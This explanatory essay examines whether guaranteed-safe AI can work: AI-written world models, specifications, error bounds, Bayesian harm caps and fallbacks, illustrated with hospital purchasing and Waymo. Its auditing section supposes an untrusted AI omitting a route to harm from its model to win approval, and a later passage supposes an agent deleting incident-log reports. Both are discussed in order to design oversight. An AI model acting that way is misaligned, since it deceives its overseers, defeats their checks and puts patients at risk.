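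In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones. Each expresses one rule, such as that a player who touches a skull dies, and the system learns how much weight to give each rule. They tested it on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, after a demonstration of less than a minute. For Montezuma's Revenge, the system wrote more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder wrote a program of fewer than 100 lines that wrongly predicted the player could fly.

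On 1,000 random frames from the game, the longer program predicted the next frame correctly 31% of the time, against 10% for WorldCoder. An agent that planned with the longer program still collected the game's first key in five of nine attempts, and no other method in the comparison ever collected it. At Pong, where games end at 21 points, the agent lost by about 12 points on average, and WorldCoder lost by 17. For each game, someone also had to repair by hand the software that picks out objects on the screen. Piriyakulkij and colleagues think that writing one big program for everything is intractable "not just for the real world, but even for Atari".

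The accuracy of a world model's predictions can be a poor guide to how well an agent plans with it. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs to serve as world models for seven text-based environments, including mazes, online shopping and household chores. Agents that consulted these programs completed 76.4% of their tasks on average, only slightly more than the 74.4% they completed with no world model. On the household chores, success dropped from 17.5% to 6%. When the researchers added a memory that helped the programs reproduce the exact wording of each observation, the predictions improved a lot, but the average success rate fell to 72.9%. A prediction can match an observation almost word for word and still be wrong about a detail the agent's plan depends on, such as whether a drawer opens.

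More recent work uses stronger coding agents. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes one that plays puzzle games with unknown rules. It writes a program to model each game, checks the program against all its observations so far, and simplifies it where it can. Rodionov calls the evidence from 25 public games preliminary. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that those public games are the easier ones, and that a complete verifier for a model of an unknown environment is generally unavailable, because past observations can show that a program is wrong but not that it will remain correct.

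AI does much better at building models when someone can declare the rules in advance. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a language model turns declared rules into programs that stay exact at every step, however far ahead they run. The paper does not claim that this method covers the open world. Even the newest models do poorly when they have only a general description to work from. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can write working three-dimensional worlds, and GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored poorly on cause and effect without a special software harness. The systems were much better at setting up the opening scene than at making the right things happen afterwards.

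Models of machines are closer to what a guarantee would need. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave sixteen language models a description and some measurements of each device, and had them build a model of it from a standard library of components such as springs, coils and gears. Four of the devices were simulated and one was a real switching magnet. Two language models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all four simulated tasks in every repetition. Almost half of the language models never produced a model as accurate as the noise in the data allowed.

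*Rethinking Scientific Modeling* (2026) reports lower scores for models of building structures. The best system solved 32% of the 128 tasks within five attempts, and most open models solved less than 3%. The systems tested included Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

Dickson, the sceptic who wrote about the Mars lander, expected in 2024 that major help from AI would come only with superintelligence. He was wrong about proofs, where AI already gives major help, though it still loses track of cause and effect in simulated scenes and so is not superintelligent in the usual sense. He also already looks too pessimistic about models of single machines. But he was mainly concerned with bodies, brains and societies, and the experiments with games and motors provide little evidence about those. A motor's components are known and textbooks have covered them for a century,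 whereas an AI modelling how a hospital ward copes with a shortage would have to discover what the components are.

### Writing specifications

A perfect model and a perfect proof are no use if the specification doesn't match what the user wants. Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The program could keep a single 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could remove every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A language model will pick one interpretation without asking, and a verifier could then prove the program correct even if the user wanted the other.

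Language models can also write conditions for checking software. In a test on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, such conditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. But it is hard to tell whether a condition is any good because, as Lahiri says, there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

He proposes two measurements that at least help. A specification is sound if it accepts correct results, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. (This is a different use of "sound" from the one for verification methods.) For instance, a program might have to list the numbers that two lists have in common, and a specification might require every number in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3, which the specification accepts. Now try four wrong answers:

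- 2, 4 fails, because 4 is not in both lists
- 2, 2 fails, because it has a repeat
- 2 alone passes
- an empty list passes

The specification catches only half of these mistakes, though expert reviewers had rated one just like it "strong". Requiring every shared number to appear in the result fixes the problem. The automated test that found it also found labelling mistakes that people had missed in other specifications.

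The hospitals could easily make the same mistake. A purchasing agent that orders nothing would satisfy a specification that only forbids bringing dangerous products into use, even though the wards would run out of supplies. Adding a requirement that no patient go without necessary treatment fixes this, but someone then has to define "necessary".

Asking the user questions can narrow the gap. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The method works because a developer can tell which of two short outputs is right. A hospital manager can't judge two purchasing policies this way, because the policies differ in what happens to thousands of patients over a year, and staff, patients and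 suppliers may want different things. Lahiri lists moving from benchmark functions to real systems as an open problem, and Ammann treats choosing an acceptable level of risk as partly a matter of deliberation and bargaining between the people affected. AI can organise that discussion and draft the result, but it can't settle the acceptable level of risk on its own.

### Testing models against reality

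One of the models Frochte and Schmidt received, of a battery-powered motor driving a load, passed every standard test even though it violated conservation of energy. In the model's simulation of one experiment, the motor drew 32.9 kilojoules from the battery and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. The model still matched the measurements almost to the limit set by sensor noise, including measurements from five experiments that no AI system had seen.

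The electrical side of such a motor follows

V = R·i + L·(di/dt) + k·ω,

where V is the battery's voltage, i the current, ω the motor's speed, and R and L the resistance and inductance. The last term is the voltage that the spinning motor generates against the battery. In a real motor of this type, the same k also determines the torque, which is k·i. This is why energy balances: the electrical power converted is k·ω·i, and so is the mechanical power produced. The AI system gave each equation its own k and fitted them separately.

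If V, R, L and the electrical k are all 1.87 times too small, every term in the equation shrinks by the same factor, and the current and speed come out unchanged. The experiments recorded only current and speed, so more experiments of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake. Checking the energy balance reveals it, and a voltmeter would too. A proof of battery life based on this model could be wrong by almost a factor of two.

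A close fit can mislead in other ways. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the language model that best fitted measurements of how gold absorbs neutrons did so partly by adding a peak that the data don't contain.

Some of these failures should be easy to prevent. Frochte and Schmidt found that 40 of the 48 properly built models that failed for the simulated systems had already missed the required accuracy on the data they were fitted to. The AI systems could have noticed this with one division. They delivered about half of those models with a report that named the problem. When the researchers stated the accuracy threshold in the task, the AI systems compared their results with it, and more of the models passed.

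AI can speed up every part of this job that happens on a computer, such as fitting parameters, running thousands of simulations and searching old records. The method in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) produced accurate models with readable mechanisms from existing neuroscience and pharmacology data. AI can also suggest which new measurement would settle a question. For example, if two linked parts of a machine move together, no recording of their motion shows which one has the friction. An AI system could propose separating them and measuring again, but someone would still have to take the machine apart.

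The time needed for measurements depends on the system. The 999 tests needed for a 99% guarantee about the car brake would take 25 minutes of braking, and a robot could do them overnight with time to reset between tests. If each test of the purchasing model means observing one hospital for a year, twenty hospitals would need 50 years to supply 999 tests, by which time the pumps, drugs and staff will have changed. Shorter tests would work for stock levels, but not for harms that take months to appear.

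Testing for rare harms takes even more data. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Simulated trials don't count towards this total, because the tester wants to check the simulator itself.

Ammann also proposes monitoring systems while they run, to check whether events still match the model. This could catch a drug shortage in its first days. But monitoring can only use what someone records, and a nurse who tapes the wrong tubing to an old pump probably doesn't enter that in the stock system.

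### Auditing a model from an untrusted AI

People don't have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because the checker examines every step. But the same AI might also have written the world model, and it could get a dangerous order approved by leaving the route to harm out of the model and then supplying a valid proof. So people need to audit the model and the specification. Ammann likewise says that as AI takes over the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions.

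Length alone might not prevent people from auditing a model. An auditor who reads 100 lines of code an hour would need 40 hours for the 4,000-line model of Montezuma's Revenge. A million-line model of the hospital network would take 10,000 hours, or about five person-years, which is less work than it took to verify seL4. The hospitals might well pay for the audit if lives depended on it.

Omissions are harder to notice than written mistakes. An auditor reading the section on pumps sees correct flow rates and alarm limits, and nothing there would make them think of tape. Experts can miss even written mistakes, as they did with the specification that allowed an empty list.

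The form of the model can make some errors much easier to find. Frochte and Schmidt required standard components because each one corresponds to a part of the device, conserves energy, and has values that an auditor can compare with a data sheet. In the energy-creating model, the motor was rebuilt from smaller permitted components, which bypassed this safeguard. The researchers then applied an energy check to every delivery for which it was suitable, which is the right response. Human behaviour has no equivalent of conservation of energy, so an auditor has no similar test for the part of the model that describes nurses.

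Another option is to commission models from several AI systems and investigate wherever they disagree. This would catch many errors, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Frochte and Schmidt found that models from different companies repeatedly settled on the same wrong parameter values. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, fourteen language models all recovered the textbook form of a law of light absorption but missed part of the actual law behind the data. If several systems learned about hospitals from the same manuals, they could all have the same gaps as the manuals, without any of them intending to deceive.

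The auditors can also use AI. Ammann wants tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can supervise many AI agents. An AI system rewarded for each omission it finds might well think of the tape, and an experienced nurse could quickly confirm that it happens. But a search that finds nothing more doesn't show that the model is complete, especially if the system doing the search is untrustworthy. Ammann lists this among the programme's open questions, noting that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She doesn't assume that the most advanced models will remain steerable through 2030.

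## Whether coarse bounds on harm would be enough

Nobody can prove that the purchasing agent will never harm a patient unless they can show that the model of the hospital leaves nothing out. Many proponents of guaranteed-safe AI would accept a cap on the probability of serious harm instead. The hospitals might ask for a guarantee that the agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death in any year. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a sound upper bound of this kind near the top of their scale of guarantees and note that the world model's predictions need not be precise.

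An upper bound on harm can require very little knowledge. Suppose the agent may switch a ward to an unfamiliar product at most ten times a year, and each switch has at most a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone. The chance that any switch kills someone that year is then at most one in 1,000, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. This holds whether or not the switches are independent, and nobody has to predict which ward will have trouble, but someone does have to justify the one in 10,000 figure.

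### How small the error rate has to be

The model might also be wrong. As Dalrymple and colleagues calculate, if its chance of error is at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.0001, the result is about 90% after 1,000 steps, 37% after 10,000 and 0.005% after 100,000. For small ε the formula is very close to e^(−nε), so the guarantee is strong only when nε is much less than 1. A 99.9% guarantee over a million steps requires an ε of about one in a billion.

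With a guarantee of 37%, the chance of harm can be lower than 63%. The proof no longer applies when the model is wrong, but most mistakes in a model of a hospital would hurt nobody. However, when the guarantee is that low, we can't use the formula to tell a careful agent from a reckless one.

The length of a step matters less than it seems to, because it only changes how many steps share the year's allowance for harm. For 99.9% safety over a year, that allowance is 0.1%, so an agent that acts once a minute needs an ε of about two in a billion, and one that acts once a day needs about three in a million.

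The kind of error ε describes matters more. The formula is valid if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step, given that none has occurred so far. If ε bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee drops to 1 − nε, which reaches zero after 10,000 steps in the example above.

The formula can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose the modellers are 99% sure whether two suppliers share a factory. The suppliers either share one all year or they don't, so that confidence holds for the whole year. Entering the 1% doubt as a daily error rate would give a guarantee of less than 3% after 365 days, which is true but too weak to be useful. Doubts about a model's structure should therefore count once, and ε should cover only errors that can newly arise.

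### Why testing cannot supply the number

Engineers usually estimate an error rate by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long this would take for aircraft software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a reliable estimate.

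Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. In one cited experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target for a system that handles ten inputs a second, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. A purchasing agent that orders once a day is also slow, but each fast test would need the world model to simulate the suppliers, nurses and patients, and simulated trials can't show how often the simulator itself is wrong.

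Redundancy is another possible solution. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n². Two independent checks that each miss one dangerous order in 30,000 would together miss one in 900 million, and about 90,000 trials would be enough to test each check separately. But if the checks have similar blind spots, and the second misses one in 100 of the orders that the first misses, together they miss one in three million, which is 300 times worse. Confirming the one-in-900-million rate by testing would take about 2.7 billion dangerous orders, because only one in 30,000 gets past the first check. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to running several versions of a program side by side, since nobody can confirm by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates. The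 objection also applies to models written by AI, since AI models from different companies have repeatedly settled on the same wrong values.

Other researchers disagree mostly about how much testing can establish. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that scientific justification exists only for claims of "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that people can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

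Self-driving cars show how well large amounts of real data can bound harm. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far they must drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Measuring their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. For injuries, which are much more common, a few million miles without one could be enough.

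Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But it drove those miles after putting the cars into service, so the evidence came too late for the decision to deploy them. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. Counting that death in Waymo's record would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

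The record on injuries is much more informative. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo calculates its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A research institute funded by insurers found 81% fewer per mile in a separate study of 50 million miles. Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

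Those miles were all on city streets. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California has barred the company's cars from freeways because they repeatedly drove into active construction zones. An error rate measured on city streets can't be assumed to hold on freeways, and the purchasing agent would face a similar problem whenever the hospitals let it buy a new kind of product.

### When errors are not random

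Even a correct error rate can mislead if the AI system is choosing among many options. Suppose 10,000 sellers offer surgical masks and the world model judges every offer correctly except one, a counterfeit that it approves. An agent that picked an approved offer at random would buy the counterfeit 0.01% of the time. But the counterfeit is the cheapest because it has no filter, so an agent that buys the cheapest approved mask picks it every time.

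This agent does not aim to hurt anyone, but it compares every offer, and a mistake in the safety model that makes a bad product look acceptable also tends to make it look like a bargain. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure which works well in normal situations can stop working once someone optimises for it.

Weaker optimisation reduces the danger. If the agent chose at random among the cheapest 1,000 offers, the chance of buying the counterfeit would be at most 0.1%, and the hospitals would pay a little more. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. An agent told to buy masks for less than 20 pence each has no reason to look further once it finds such an offer, whereas an agent told to pay as little as possible has to keep searching.

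Random choice doesn't protect against a deliberate opponent. A seller who learned which tests the model relies on could design a product to pass them and list it 500 times. The hospitals would then learn very little from an error rate measured on last year's offers. So for a capable optimiser, or in a market with dishonest sellers, ε has to limit the error in every situation the agent or its opponents could bring about. Such a limit is much harder to justify than a limit on the average error.

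### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a bound on harm that holds while the true theory of the world is still unknown. They start with a set of theories, each of which gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. Each theory has a prior probability, its plausibility before any data, which Bayes' rule combines with the data to give a posterior probability.

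They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the right member may be outvoted. If it always follows the member who predicts the most harm, its estimate of harm is never too low, but one far-fetched theory could block every action. The method therefore considers only members whose theories are still plausible, and follows the one who predicts the most harm.

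Here is an invented example. The hospitals are deciding whether to rely on two suppliers for a drug, and they consider three theories.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The suppliers are independent | 90% | 0.1% |
| They use the same shipping route | 9% | 2% |
| They use the same factory | 1% | 30% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.57%. If the factory theory is true, that is far too low.

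When data are independent samples from an unchanging source, Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's posterior by its chance of harm, pick the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's chance of harm as the estimate. Here the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.003, so they would pick the factory theory and estimate a 30% chance of harm. They prove that after enough data, this estimate is never below the true chance of harm, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

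A hospital that an AI system is changing doesn't produce data like that, so they prove a second result that doesn't need this assumption. It ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays on the list if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory above it. The cap is the highest chance of harm under any theory on the list. If α is 0.05, the factory theory drops out and the cap is 2%. If α is 0.005, it stays and the cap is 30%.

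If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the list, and the cap is never too low. The true theory's probability has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior value, just as the gambler with £1 has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20. So for 95% confidence with α at 0.005, the true theory must have had a prior above 10%. With α at 0.05, no prior is high enough, so the 2% cap has no 95% guarantee.

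A simpler version of the result divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example, this gives a cap of 60% when the prior is 10%, but 600% when the prior is 1%, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 100%.

The stronger version has a similar weakness when there are many theories. If the modellers spread their prior evenly over a million theories, α has to be below one in 20 million, and an alarming theory with a posterior of one in ten million can still set the cap. Data will eliminate theories that make wrong predictions about what people have observed, but not a theory that agrees with every hospital record so far and differs only about what happens with a new kind of tubing. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. It is most serious for new actions, for which the hospitals most need a bound.

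The true theory must also have a prior above zero, so someone must have included it in the set. If it is missing and the samples are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories that are statistically closest to it. Closeness is averaged over all the data, so a theory could fit millions of ordinary orders very well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

The experiment in the paper is a small game in which an agent has up to 25 turns to choose among ten arms of a slot machine, which explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit. The agent favours arms with high rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. The rewards depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, which gives 1,024 theories, all equally probable at the start. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a threshold.

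Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. With α near zero, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that used the average over all theories. A 95% guarantee in this game requires α below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. The guardrail had these limits even though the true theory was certain to be in the set and a computer could list every alternative.

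With a risk threshold of 10% per turn, even a guardrail that used the true theory often let the machine explode. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion, because the chance of avoiding one is (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.9²⁵, or about 7%.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the records of harm. For example, the purchasing agent might be able to delete reports from the hospitals' incident log. One theory predicts harm to patients, and another predicts entries in the log. While the log is accurate, the two make the same predictions, so data can't separate them. If α is small enough, both probably stay on the list. The guardrail can then block the first attempt if the first theory counts tampering as harm. After a successful attempt, the data would start to favour the wrong theory.

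Bengio has since developed this line of work under the name Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Its estimates of harm could control what a separate agent may do. Removing goals from the estimator addresses the worry that it might mislead people on purpose. The agent could still find unintentional errors in the estimates, and Bengio and colleagues describe such loopholes as an unsolved problem. They also expect to need neural networks to approximate the posteriors, which adds an error that the theorems don't cover.

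### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Sometimes modellers can't justify any prior but can justify a range of probabilities. An interval Markov model, for example, gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability that a system moves from one state to another. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to handle such imprecise probabilities alongside Bayesian ones.

For example, a hospital's monthly delivery of a drug might be

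- on time, with a probability between 90% and 99%
- late, with a probability between 1% and 8%
- lost, with a probability between 0% and 3%.

A late delivery has a 5% chance of harming a patient, and a lost one has a 20% chance. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the ranges are the same whatever happened the month before.

To find the worst case, the verifier assigns as much probability as it can to the worst outcome, then to the next worst. Lost deliveries get 3%, and because at least 90% of deliveries must be on time, late ones get the remaining 7%. The chance of harm in a month is then 0.03 × 0.2 + 0.07 × 0.05, or 0.95%. In the best case, 99% of deliveries are on time and 1% are late, so the monthly chance is 0.05%. Over a year, the chance of harm is between 0.6% and 10.8%. If the hospitals' limit is 15%, the plan passes without anyone having to choose a single figure for lost deliveries.

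Over ten years the range is from 5.8% to 68%, which is too wide to be of much use to the hospitals. Starting with wider ranges would make the result this uninformative sooner. If the modellers knew nothing about deliveries, they would have to allow for all of them being lost, and the upper limit would be 93% after one year.

The limits also have to hold in every month. A strike or an epidemic might push lost deliveries to 30% for several months in a row. If the modellers took the 3% from quiet years, the cap would be wrong even if they calculated it correctly.

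### Comparing with doing nothing

Patients already suffer from drug shortages without any AI agent, so a limit of one in 1,000 on the chance of a shortage would rule out every possible agent, including one that made things better. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

Bounding only the risk an agent adds can give a much tighter bound than bounding the total risk. Suppose the chance of a serious shortage next winter is between 1% and 10%, depending on how bad the flu season is, and the agent would add at most 0.1 percentage points whatever the season. The cap on total risk is 10.1%, but the cap on what the agent adds is 0.1 points, because the uncertainty about flu affects the risk equally with and without the agent and cancels out. The verifier has to compare the two risks within the same flu season. If it calculated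 the two ranges separately and subtracted the lowest baseline from the highest risk, it would get a cap of 9.1 points.

"Doing nothing" is hard to define for a system that people depend on. If neither the agent nor anyone else orders anything, the wards run out of supplies within weeks. Harm is then nearly certain in the baseline, so almost any agent looks like an improvement and the bound is vacuous. The hospitals' old purchasing department would be a fairer comparison.

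That comparison becomes less reliable over time. Once the agent has been in use for two years, the old buyers will have found other jobs. If the verifier resets the baseline to the risk of stopping the agent today, the baseline risk might rise from 3% to 60%, and an agent with a 50% risk would pass. If the verifier keeps the original baseline, someone has to estimate how a department that no longer exists would have coped with this year's shortages. No experiment can check that estimate, although similar hospitals that never adopted the agent would provide some evidence.

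### Short horizons and fallbacks

Because errors accumulate, the hospitals could approve the agent for only a week at a time and verify it again before each renewal, with a backup ready in case verification fails. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors to check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over before those assumptions fail. The backup would have a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about the world, and there could be several levels of backup.

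The formula still applies when a proof is renewed each week. If each week's guarantee is 99.99%, the guarantee for a year is about 99.5%, the same as for a single proof covering all 52 weeks with the same weekly error rate. Renewal helps because it brings in new information. For example, a stock count replaces a prediction of the stock, so small errors can't grow from week to week. A monitor might also detect that the model is wrong before anyone gets hurt. If it catches nine errors in ten, the effective ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001, and the guarantee after 10,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

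The monitor can't catch harm that appears after the period it covers. Suppose the agent buys 100 cheap hip implants a month, and they start to fail after three years. A proof that no patient comes to harm within a month of an order would be valid every month. By the time the first implant failed, 3,600 patients could have these implants.

A condition on the end of each period can solve this for some kinds of harm, as in the proofs that require the reachable set to end inside the set it started from. If every week must end with at least four weeks' supply of each drug, a slow decline in stock can't go unnoticed over a series of short proofs. For the implants, the condition would have to be that no patient has an implant that will fail later. Checking that would require predicting three years ahead, so the short horizon wouldn't make the check any easier.

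Stopping is the usual fallback for a car, but it worked badly in San Francisco in December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut the power and the traffic lights went out. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which draws on Fast Company's reading of city records, reports that Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. Many of them instead stayed where they were, as they do in any situation they can't interpret. Remote operators were the next backup, but they had more requests than they could handle. Cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. Workers had to remove about 60 of them by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

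One stopped car is usually safe, but hundreds stopped in the same city are not, and a power cut can stop them all at once. The cars and the operators also failed together, as two checks do when both miss the same problem. Verifying the fallback for one car on an otherwise normal street would not have revealed either problem.

The fallback for the purchasing agent would be to return the work to people. If that takes ten days and the wards hold seven days' supply, patients go without for three days. The hospitals can fix this by holding more stock and keeping a few experienced buyers, and any comparison with a system that needs no such backup should include those costs. They would also need enough buyers to cover all twenty hospitals at once, since a fault in the agent would probably affect all of them.

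Where no safe fallback exists, the verifier can still require that the agent never start anything it can't safely abandon. This rule works for a car about to enter a junction and for an order that the hospitals can cancel. It rules out actions that nobody can reverse, unless a single proof covers all their consequences in advance. Publishing the guide to servicing gas boilers is one such action. Even if the publisher corrects the text the next morning, some readers may already have left the valve open.
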